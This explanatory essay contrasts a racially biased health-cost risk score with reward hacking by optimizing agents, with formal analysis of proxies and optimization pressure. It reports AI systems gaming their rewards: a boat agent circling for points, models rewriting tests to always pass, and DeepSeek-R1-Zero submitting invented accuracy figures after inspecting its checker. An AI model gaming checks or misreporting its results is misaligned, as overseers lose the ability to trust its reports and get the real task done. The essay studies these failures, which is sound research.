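# Weak fitting versus strong optimization against a flawed proxy

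## A biased risk score and a hacked reward: the two cases and the terms

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people want but cannot readily measure. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which patients will be sickest next year might use what their care cost last year. A programmer who wants an agent that races well might use the game's running score. Training a system on a proxy is often the only practical option, and it often works, but it causes problems where the proxy doesn't match the aim. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target.

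Research on algorithmic bias is mostly about risk scores, the numbers a predictive model uses to rank people for help, scrutiny or refusal. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, is mostly about agents, which choose actions and learn from the resulting rewards. A risk score only reproduces its proxy, while an agent searches for ways to raise its proxy. One well-known failure of a risk score comes from American health care, and a well-known failure of an agent comes from a video game.

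### The health-cost score

Large health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and closer coordination. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used commercial product. Outside auditors usually see only a product's outputs, but they also had its inputs, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records.

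The product rests on two substitutions. Health systems want to know which patients would gain most from the program, but that is a causal question and hard to answer from records. They assume instead that the neediest patients gain most, so the task becomes predicting need. The developers then needed a recorded variable to stand for need, and they chose cost. Cost is convenient because many data sets contain it and it needs no cleaning, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The choice was also conventional. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

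Each year the algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications, detailed costs) to predict total medical spending for the coming year. It does not use race. The hospital in the audit ranked its patients by predicted spending and automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrollment in the program. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent background data to their primary-care doctors and asked them to consider the program.

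The auditors studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015: 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, over about 100,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year). All of them had insurance. The main test was calibration. A score $R$ is calibrated across two groups, for some outcome $Y$, if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

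$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The auditors ran this test with two outcomes, the cost of the patient's later care and the patient's health. They measured health by the number of active chronic conditions and by clinical readings such as blood sugar and blood pressure.

The score was nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients; in the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But the score was badly biased as a measure of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anemia and cholesterol showed the same pattern.

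A gap in spending reconciles the two results. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that even insured patients face, such as transport, work and child care, and to problems in the relationship between Black patients and their doctors, including distrust and discrimination. They do not estimate how much each cause contributes. Whatever the causes, a Black patient had to be sicker to generate the same costs, so a model that predicted costs correctly gave equal scores to unequally sick people. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. The fault lay in the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Researchers call this label bias, meaning a systematic gap between the recorded label and the true outcome, often larger for one group than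 another.

To measure the effect, the auditors simulated a selection without the disparity. They replaced White patients above a cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The widely cited figures of 17.7% and 46.5% describe the automatic list. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, after doctors and administrators had input, 19.2% were Black. The simulation also uses how sick each patient actually was, which no predictor knows in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what an improved score would achieve. The disparity is visible only when one compares how sick the selected patients were, because 17.7% was already above the Black share of the whole sample, 11.9%. The manufacturer repeated the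 analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same pattern, most of which disappeared in a first trial of a different label.

### The boat that circled

The other example dates from 2016, when OpenAI was training agents on video games by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race that most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

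The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way up the track.

The assumption had looked safe because people who play a racing game mostly try to win the race, so their high scores do go with good racing. The agent was rewarded only for points, and it learned to play in a way that the human record gave no reason to expect.

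Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward in ways that fail the true goal. Current agents still do it. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

### Two training problems

In both cases, the true goal, $G$, is what the designers or the public want, such as good health or a race well run. The proxy, $M$, is the measurable quantity used in its place. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these letters. If the proxy is a label, training reduces the model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the recorded labels. If the proxy is a reward, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

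| | Health-cost score | Boat-racing agent |
|---|---|---|
| True goal ($G$) | Find the patients who most need extra care | Finish quickly, ahead of the other boats |
| Proxy ($M$) | Medical spending in the coming year | Points in the game |
| What training adjusts | A predictor, from claims record to dollar figure | A policy, from state of the game to next move |
| Where the examples come from | Records of past patients | The agent's own play |

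For the score, the training problem is to minimize expected loss over a fixed body of examples:

$$\min_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),\, m)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a patient's claims record, $m$ is the spending that followed, $f$ is the predictor, $\ell$ is the loss and $D$ is the collection of past cases. For the boat, the problem is to maximize expected reward over situations that the policy itself brings about:

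$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is one run of the game from start to finish, and $R(\tau)$ is the total of points earned in it.

The symbol to watch is the one under each expectation sign. In the first problem it is $D$, and $D$ stays the same whatever $f$ does. Adjusting $f$ changes the size of the errors and nothing else. If the loss is squared error, the best possible $f$ returns the average spending of all patients with the same record, and once training has reached that point there is nothing left to gain. No setting of $f$ can make a past patient have spent more. In the second problem the policy itself sits under the expectation sign. It determines which situations occur, and so one way to raise the total is to steer toward situations where points come easily. The lagoon was such a situation. (Once a hospital acts on a score,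 the score may start to affect next year's records, but that happens outside the training problem as written here.)

It doesn't matter that one problem minimizes and the other maximizes, because, as Maier and colleagues point out, minimizing a loss $L$ is the same as maximizing $\exp(-L)$. Their framework treats prediction error and reward as two versions of one feedback term. For simplicity, their general argument assumes that the model does not influence its own data, though they acknowledge that real models often do.

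$G$ appears in neither problem. Designers include $M$ because they expect it to track $G$, usually based on past data, but past data support that expectation less than they seem to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that even when $M$ and the target correlate positively in a reference population, the policy with the highest expected $M$ may not have the highest expected target value. The paper also cautions that not every proxy turns harmful and that stronger optimization does not always make things worse.

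### What "optimization pressure" can mean

Discussions of Goodhart's law often use the phrase "optimization pressure", which roughly means how hard a process pushes the proxy up. Papers measure it in different ways. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), it depends on how aggressively a controlling policy searches against the component that grades the work. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), it is a parameter that rises as the constraints on an agent loosen. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a related term, "optimizing power". At zero power, the probabilities of different states of the world stay the same, and as the power grows, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. Applying one paper's meaning to another leads to mistakes. When comparing the risk score with the boat, pressure can mean how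 close the fit is, how strict the selection is, or how far the search moves.

Closeness of fit is how nearly a model's outputs match its labels. More data or a larger model can improve it, up to the limit of what the inputs can predict. A hospital that improves the fit of its cost score forecasts spending more accurately but doesn't change spending. Overfitting complicates this slightly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggest in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that overfitting can be regarded as a special case of Goodhart's law, with performance on a finite sample as the proxy and performance on new cases as the goal. For the hospital, overfitting would mean that the score predicts old patients' bills better than new patients' bills. The gap between bills and sickness is a separate problem, and it can be just as large in a model that doesn't overfit.

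Strictness of selection means how small a top fraction the user keeps. The hospital's two cutoffs apply different degrees of strictness to the same score, with the same fit. Of every 100 patients, 45 clear the lower cutoff and 3 clear the upper. Maier and colleagues likewise define strong optimization pressure as keeping only the candidates whose proxy value falls in the top fraction $\alpha$, as $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero. Their candidates are trained models rather than patients. A stricter cutoff can greatly change who gets through, but it only selects from patients already on the list, even when it returns a single patient.

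Search is different because the system generates its own behavior, and the question becomes how far that behavior has moved. The starting point is the base policy $\pi_0$, the rule in place before optimization begins. The usual measure of distance from it is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

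which is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as the new policy comes to favor outputs $y$ that the old one rarely produced. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, the task is to maximize expected proxy reward while keeping this divergence within a budget $K$.

Gao and colleagues measured the distance for two ways of pushing a language model toward higher reward. The reward came from a reward model, a second model that developers ordinarily train to predict human judgments and then use as the source of reward. (A reward model is thus fitted to labels, much as a risk score is, before anything searches against it.) In the first method, best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The resulting divergence has an exact formula:

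$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence from the base policy is about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) with 1,000 answers and about 10 with 60,000. Generating sixty times as many answers adds only about four nats because every candidate still comes from the base policy, so best-of-$n$ is mostly selection, with a little search. The second method is reinforcement learning, where each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Without a constraint, divergence under this method grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

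Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization pressure across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases the divergence without any optimization, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. The measure is consistent within one method, but in their experiments reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for a comparable effect. The cost score cannot be placed on this scale because its training involves no policy whose behavior could change.

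Reach, the number of people a system affects, is often confused with these quantities, but it is not a form of optimization. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply risk-prediction tools of the audited type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. That estimate covers the whole class of tools, of which the audited product is one of the largest examples. If twice as many hospitals bought the same score and used the same cutoff, the total harm would roughly double, but the fit and the strictness of selection would not change. When people complain that a biased score does damage "at scale", they usually mean its reach. The boat case, by contrast, involved a great deal of search and hurt nobody.

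### The question in dispute

The reports of these two failures describe them in similar words. Obermeyer and colleagues warned of "convenient, seemingly effective proxies", and OpenAI warned of "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Some writers treat the two as the same kind of failure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, says that reward hacking can occur wherever one measure stands in for another, even without reinforcement learning. Rogero's example is a set of models trained on labeled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The models learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

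On that view, the health-cost score is an early, large and unusually well-documented case of what alignment researchers worry about, and its lessons should carry over to agents more or less directly. The contrary view starts from the difference between the two expectations. The score accurately predicted cost, a flawed proxy, and further training would not have made it search for ways to exploit that proxy, as the agent did when it found the lagoon. If the search is what makes a flawed proxy dangerous, the audit of the score may be a poor guide to how agents fail, how the damage changes as systems improve, and what would repair it.

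## The case for treating biased scores as precedents

A year before the audit of the health-cost score appeared, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) wrote in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that problems of fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems". They call an AI system misaligned whenever it chooses its behavior by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Their fairness example is hiring, where an employer wants software to separate applicants by ability but not by gender or race. Their list of alignment problems also includes reward hacking and the problem of building agents that let people switch them off.

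### Terms that nobody wrote down

The two authors support this grouping by comparing it to contracts. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the wishes of the principal, the person who hired the agent. In practice, people can rarely write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out exceptions that both parties intend, such as not having to deliver through a hurricane or pay for rotten peas.

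Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts are incomplete and rewards are faulty for similar reasons. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and it takes effort to think of more and write them down. Some conditions are also useless in a contract because no court could verify them, just as some goals are useless as rewards because no known technique can turn them into a reward. The first reason applies to the boat race, since nobody at OpenAI had imagined the lagoon. The other two apply to the health-cost score, because spending was already in the claims data, while no column recorded need and constructing one would have taken work. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts. For example, a judge can read the hurricane into the contract for peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield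 want researchers to build AI that can draw on similar outside structure.

They also raise a problem with their own comparison. A human agent has private interests, while an AI system has only the goal its designer sets. They answer that once the stated reward and the true goal diverge, the human and the system each act to do well by a different standard, and they call such systems "weakly strategic". This answer applies only to systems that act. A model that predicts bills does not act, so the part of contract theory about incentives is of little use for the health-cost score. The part about missing terms applies to both the score and the boat.

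Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, use the philosophy of technology to connect biased algorithms to value alignment. They start with the low bridges that Robert Moses designed for New York, which limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighborhoods. They argue that technologies can lock in values, and that algorithmic bias is the form this takes in machine learning. They cite the health-cost audit alongside face analysis and predictive policing, and call the shared fault "social value misalignment", meaning that the systems depart from fairness and from what society wants of them. However, they describe the audit loosely, as an example of health-care diagnostics that perform poorly for women and non-white people. The score did not diagnose anything, and it predicted its target about equally well for Black and White patients.

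They discuss reward hacking later in their chapter, using the boat as the example, and attribute it to different causes, namely autonomy, intelligence and powerful learning by optimization. They argue that AI raises moral questions beyond those of earlier large technologies because artificial agents can find solutions, or ways of failing, that surprise their designers. From fairness research they mainly take a question about ends. Alignment researchers have mostly studied one operator with one agent, but an agent could do exactly what its operator intends and still fail everyone else it affects, a situation fairness researchers have long studied. The biased score is therefore a good precedent for arguments about whose values count, but whether it helps predict how agents go wrong remains an open question.

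### Passing the wrong test

The argument for a shared structure has four steps:

1. Someone substitutes a measurable target for a goal.
2. The system does well on the target.
3. Tests against the target show success.
4. The failure appears only when someone measures the goal separately.

The substitution in the first step often happens more than once. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives predictive policing as an example. The stated goal is to reduce crime. Developers replace that goal with predicting where crime will occur, and since nobody can observe future crime, they train on past arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. LaCroix puts this in the same category as reward hacking, arguing that a model cannot distinguish its proxy from the task behind it.

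The third step follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose one could express need in dollars, and let $b_a$ be the average amount by which recorded spending $m$ exceeds need $G$ in group $a$. The amount is negative for a group that gets less care than it needs. If a score $R$ is calibrated for spending, then

$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid R, a] = R, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G \mid R, a] = R - b_a.$$

A developer who checks the score against new spending records is testing the equation on the left, which does not contain $b_a$. More records make the check more precise but don't reveal the gap. This is why Mullainathan, one of the auditors, could list the score's calibration for cost under the heading "Where is algorithm going right?" in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*.

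The boat also fits all four steps, though the fourth took almost no effort because anyone who watched the screen could see that it wasn't racing. The auditors of the health-cost score needed records that outsiders seldom get. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The score may be the more instructive case for an AI system whose work nobody can judge at a glance.

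However, the second step covers both the score reproducing old records and the agent searching for points. So the four steps support inferences that depend only on the gap between the target and the goal, but they can't predict how a system will behave given that gap.

### Who gets into the records

In the health-cost case, somebody picked the wrong column. The same two researchers had earlier described a version in which nobody makes an obvious choice. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) write that health data are unusual because they measure both the outcome, $y$, and the inputs, $x$, imperfectly. They warn that algorithms built on such data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment.

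Stroke is one of the outcomes that medical algorithms try to predict. Before a stroke can enter the records, the patient has to notice something wrong and seek care, and a doctor has to suspect a stroke, confirm it and enter the diagnosis. Leaving mistaken diagnoses aside, the chance of a recorded stroke is a product:

$$P(\text{recorded} \mid x) = P(\text{stroke} \mid x) \times P(\text{seeks care} \mid \text{stroke}, x) \times P(\text{diagnosed} \mid \text{stroke, seeks care}, x)$$

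A model that fits the records perfectly predicts the stroke rate multiplied by the rates at which people seek care and doctors recognize strokes, although a doctor wants only the stroke rate. In an invented example, two groups each have 10 strokes per 1,000 people. In the first group, 90% of those affected seek care and doctors recognize 90% of the strokes they see, which gives 8.1 recorded strokes per 1,000 people. In the second, the rates are 60% and 80%, which gives 4.8. The model will rate the second group's risk about 40% lower, and a test on new records from the same hospitals will count that wrong estimate as accurate.

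The inputs have the same defect. People who often see doctors tend to have more entries in their records, and doctors are more likely to diagnose their strokes. A routine test unrelated to the brain could therefore become a useful predictor, because it identifies people who go to appointments. If the hospital then offers preventive care to those with the highest predicted risk, it will give extra care to the people who already get the most.

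A related problem arises when doctors supply the labels directly. In a 2023 slide deck, Obermeyer cites studies of eye disease, heart tracings and pathology slides in which the algorithm learns from human readings, and concludes that it learns to automate human judgment. High accuracy in such a study partly reflects agreement with doctors, including on the cases they get wrong.

A label can be correct and still measure the wrong thing. *AI Governance in Higher Education*, a course design published in 2025, describes a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. It explains that doctors had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, so fewer of them died. The deaths in the data were real, but the model had learned the risk that remains after the usual treatment, and a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk without it. The philosopher Eran Tal calls this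 mismatch target specification bias. In a summary of Tal's paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that better data or better models cannot remove it by themselves.

These cases strengthen the precedent because they show that the first step of the argument does not depend on a careless designer. A column headed "stroke" looks like the goal, and a designer needs some knowledge of hospitals to see that it is a proxy.

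### How recent authors use the comparison

Several works from 2025 and 2026 treat biased predictors as straightforward examples of misalignment. The course design just mentioned puts reward hacking and proxies for patient health under one heading. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) is a proposal for assuring AI in health care. In a passage about specifying values for AI systems such as language models, it uses the example of cost standing in for need to illustrate "proxy failure". The first example of a misaligned model in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is software that disproportionately rejects loan applicants from minority groups, and the second is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user.

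The loan example shows how the comparison can mislead. The paper suggests that the bias might come from a part of the model that changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. The health-cost score's bias came from its label, so an engineer looking for such a part would probably have found nothing to fix. The paper also says that misalignment in its examples is easier to identify because the systems pursue no long-term goal. That is fair as a comparison with a scheming agent, but the health-cost score had no long-term goal either, and finding its fault took unusual access.

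*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the category wider still. It defines an alignment problem as any case where the quantity a system learns from differs from what its designers want. Its first example is an ordinary classifier, whose designer wants few errors but trains it to reduce the hinge loss because that is easier to compute with. By this definition, the health-cost score is misaligned, and so is nearly every classifier in use. The definition may be useful for proving theorems about proxies, but it can't settle whether a biased score is a good precedent for an agent, because it puts both in the same category without comparing them.

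Großmann (2026) objects to this sort of breadth in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, and the objection applies to biased scores as precedents, although Großmann does not discuss them. A harmful outcome does not by itself prove misalignment, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. If people reconstruct the intention after the harm, almost any bad result counts as "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann would have analysts judge a system against a target fixed in advance, much as courts in negligence cases consider what someone could have known at the time.

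The health-cost score mostly passes this test. The programs existed to help patients with complex needs, and the auditors measured whether the sickest patients got in. But the hospitals' aims were mixed. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the auditors thought the focus on cost was reasonable on some level, partly because most health systems want to hold down spending. The score worked for a manager who wanted to find expensive patients. LaCroix accepts that a system can be aligned relative to one party and misaligned relative to another, and that no further fact decides whether it is aligned overall. The boat race raises no such dispute, since everyone involved wanted the boat to race.

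### Targets, audits and habits

The most direct lesson of the biased scores is that the best training target is not always the thing you care about. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) studies models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating the loss function as an incentive scheme. Training with an ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards worked better than weighting the errors during training to reflect a human's priorities, for example by penalizing a missed case more than a false alarm. Weighting the errors during training made the predictions worse even by the weighted standard.

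Adjusting a score afterwards helps much less when the label itself is biased. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reexamines the health-cost score using 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that the original auditors released. Even after the paper maps the score onto health conditions, it underpredicts Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Designers of agents also have to choose where to intervene, and they first need to know whether the measurements are wrong or only weighted wrongly.

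The second lesson is to audit against a measure that was not used in training. Such an audit reveals disparities only between the groups that someone chooses to compare. In the same reanalysis, a model trained on the cost label overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that an audit by race alone would miss.

The second measure is often available for only a small share of cases. In work on heart attacks, Obermeyer trains models on the results of tests for blocked coronary arteries, which are closer to the truth than a doctor's opinion. The researchers can easily check predictions for patients who had the test, but 98–99% did not, so they also look for indirect signs of a missed heart attack and for situations in which patients were tested nearly at random. Auditors of AI agents will need similar indirect evidence wherever the true outcome is hard to observe.

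Institutions also have reasons to keep a convenient proxy after its faults are known. A laboratory can drop one boat game from its benchmark in an afternoon, but a hospital that stops using cost as its proxy has to assemble a measure of need, clean the data and defend the measure to the people who pay. A vendor who does that work may also look worse as long as buyers compare products by how well they predict spending, as the actuaries did.

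## The case that fitting and searching fail in different ways

Biased scores and hacked rewards both start from a gap between the proxy and the goal. Fitting leaves that gap about as large as it was in the records, while searching for higher reward can make it much larger.

### What training does to the gap

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average bill among patients with the same record $x$. The reason is that the expected loss for those patients splits into two parts:

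$$\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-m)^2 \mid x] = \big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[m \mid x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m \mid x)$$

No predictor can reduce the variance, and the other part is zero only when the prediction equals the average. If need again has a dollar value $G$, that prediction is

$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid x] + \mathbb{E}[m-G \mid x].$$

The last term is the label's average error for patients of this kind. The model learns all of this error, but training does not reward enlarging it. If bills understate need by $1,800 for some kind of patient, a well-trained model will also understate need by $1,800. A model that understated need by $3,000 would predict bills less well, and more training would shrink its error toward $1,800.

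A reward has no correct value for the agent to return to, since more is always better. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[M] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[M-G].$$

This arithmetic shows where the damage comes from. The last term is the average amount by which the proxy overstates the goal across the policy's actions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls it the proxy gap. Training pushes up $\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]$ by changing what the policy does, which also changes the gap. The proxy and the goal rise together if the policy moves toward actions whose proxy is high because they are good. If it moves toward actions whose proxy is high by mistake, the gap widens, and the goal falls when the gap grows by more than the proxy does.

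Some proxy errors don't make search dangerous. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the goal plus a constant ranks every action correctly, so an agent can maximize it safely. An agent that maximizes the proxy $M$ may also find a high value where the gap between proxy and goal is small, since it isn't trying to maximize that gap. Search does harm when the proxy overrates some actions more than others and the agent can reach the overrated ones.

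### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent can take three actions, and its base policy chooses among them as follows.

| Action | How often the base policy takes it | Proxy ($M$) | True goal ($G$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1.9% | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

Under the base policy, the proxy averages 6.023 and the goal 6.013, a gap of 0.01. The proxy is exactly right for 999 of every 1,000 actions. An auditor who checked 100 actions at random would have a 90% chance of finding no errors.

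An imitator trained on records of this behavior copies its frequencies, so it takes C once in a thousand times and its goal value stays at about 6.01. A maximizer compares the proxy values 6, 7 and 10 and takes C every time. The proxy value rises to 10, the goal value drops to 0, and the gap between them becomes a thousand times larger, even though the proxy is the same.

A weaker search would have helped somewhat. If the agent takes the best of $n$ draws by proxy value, the expected goal value is $7(0.999)^n - (0.98)^n$. This is 6.11 with 10 draws and peaks at about 6.30 with around 55, because B usually turns up long before C. With 1,000 draws it falls to 2.57. The imitator gets neither the gain nor the loss. Wahi worked out a similar example with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrated rare outputs, selection first raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 and then drove it toward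 0.10, but the true reward fell from the start when the proxy overrated the most common output.

The imitator does well here only because the base policy did well. Fitting would have preserved the flaws of a bad starting point just as closely. The health-cost score, for example, imitated bills that already had a large gap between spending and need, so the score reproduced that gap.

A good fit also does not protect someone who later searches against the fitted model. A reward model trained on this table would correctly learn that the proxy gives C a 10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains more generally that accurate predictions on the training responses guarantee little about a policy optimized against the reward, which may produce responses that were rare or absent in the training data.

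### The same contrast in language models

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task similar to the three-action example. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test that checks the answer, and it can edit both. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the goal is a correct answer to the original puzzle. The researchers computed whether the goal was met separately and never used that result in training.

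The researchers collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always returned "True". The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the answers, and these models almost never cheated. When they next trained the models with reinforcement learning on the proxy, several began to exploit the test within 100 steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation.

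The experiment also complicates the contrast, because search does not always find the exploit and imitation can teach it. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. Llama 3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after imitating the contaminated answers. When the researchers raised the share of cheating in a fixed set of 2,000 examples from 5% to 10% or 20%, cheating began earlier. But after imitation, the rate of cheating stayed close to zero until the models were rewarded for passing the test.

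*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. The tasks took many steps and could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checked its work, saw that the script never opened the file holding the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

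The comparison is suggestive, but as Thaman acknowledges, it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models also differ in the rest of their later training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, although models with near-zero shortcut rates on those tasks took more on harder versions.

### "Strategic" and "agnostic" misalignment

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) tried to prove mathematically that fitting and searching fail in different ways. They objected that the usual accounts of the alignment problem apply to every technology. Cattle farming produces methane and combustion engines warm the climate, though nobody designed either to do so. They argued that if any unforeseen harm counts as misalignment, no technology is safe and the concept is useless.

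They therefore separate two kinds of misalignment. It is "strategic" if the learner changes the distribution of events in the world while it is optimizing its reward. It is "agnostic" if the distribution stays fixed during optimization and the harm comes afterwards. Their strategic example is a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. When the puzzled passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and cruise the highway empty, which earns an excellent reward. Their agnostic example is Netflix. Its recommendation system learned viewers' preferences from recorded data, and binge-watching appeared only after the company put the system to use. (They add that nobody yet knows whether binge-watching is bad for society.)

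The formal version uses an "alignment verifier", a function that assigns 1 to a sequence of world states if the sequence is acceptable to people and 0 otherwise. A distribution over sequences is $\delta$-aligned if the verifier accepts a sequence drawn from it with probability at least $1-\delta$. A learner is non-strategic if it trains in a "buffered" environment, such as a simulator, and its final policy produces a $\delta$-aligned distribution there.

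Their first theorem is that learning from data is non-strategic. The proof treats the data set as the environment:

1. At each step, the environment draws an example $(x, y)$ at random, and the learner sees $x$.
2. The learner's prediction $h(x)$ is its action, and its reward is the negative of the loss.
3. The prediction has no effect on which examples come up.
4. The verifier sees the examples but not the predictions, so it cannot tell one predictor from another. If the original distribution was aligned, it stays aligned whatever the learner does.

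Under this construction, supervised learning is admittedly a "special degenerate case" of reinforcement learning in which the agent's actions don't affect the environment. On this account, the important difference is whether the learner's actions can change what happens, not what the algorithm is called.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the verifier accepts the original data. The data behind the health-cost score reflect unequal spending on equally sick patients, and if the verifier rejects that inequality, the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the verifier does not use the predictions, but the score's predictions were the problem. A score that ranked every Black patient last would satisfy the theorem equally well.

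The second assumption also causes trouble on the other side. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a verifier limited to states loses no generality, presumably because each action can be recorded as part of the next state. But if the actions are recorded here, the verifier's input includes the predictions and the proof fails. If they are not, the same reasoning implies that the maximizer in the three-action example is safe, because choosing C does not affect the situation it faces next. A chatbot trained on single replies is in much the same position, since its reply does not affect the next prompt. Yet Gao and colleagues found that optimizing for a reward model's score can lower the quality of such replies. The theorem establishes that fitting does not alter the records, which is enough for the argument about mechanism but does not separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

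The paper goes further and treats agnostic harms as outside the alignment problem, even though they could be catastrophic. It attributes them to malicious use or to "butterfly effects", the remote consequences that any technology may have. The health-cost score fits neither description. Nobody meant harm, and the harm followed directly from using the score as intended. It came from a choice of label that the developers could have checked in advance. "Agnostic" correctly describes how this harm arose, but that does not make the harm less serious or excuse the people who chose the label.

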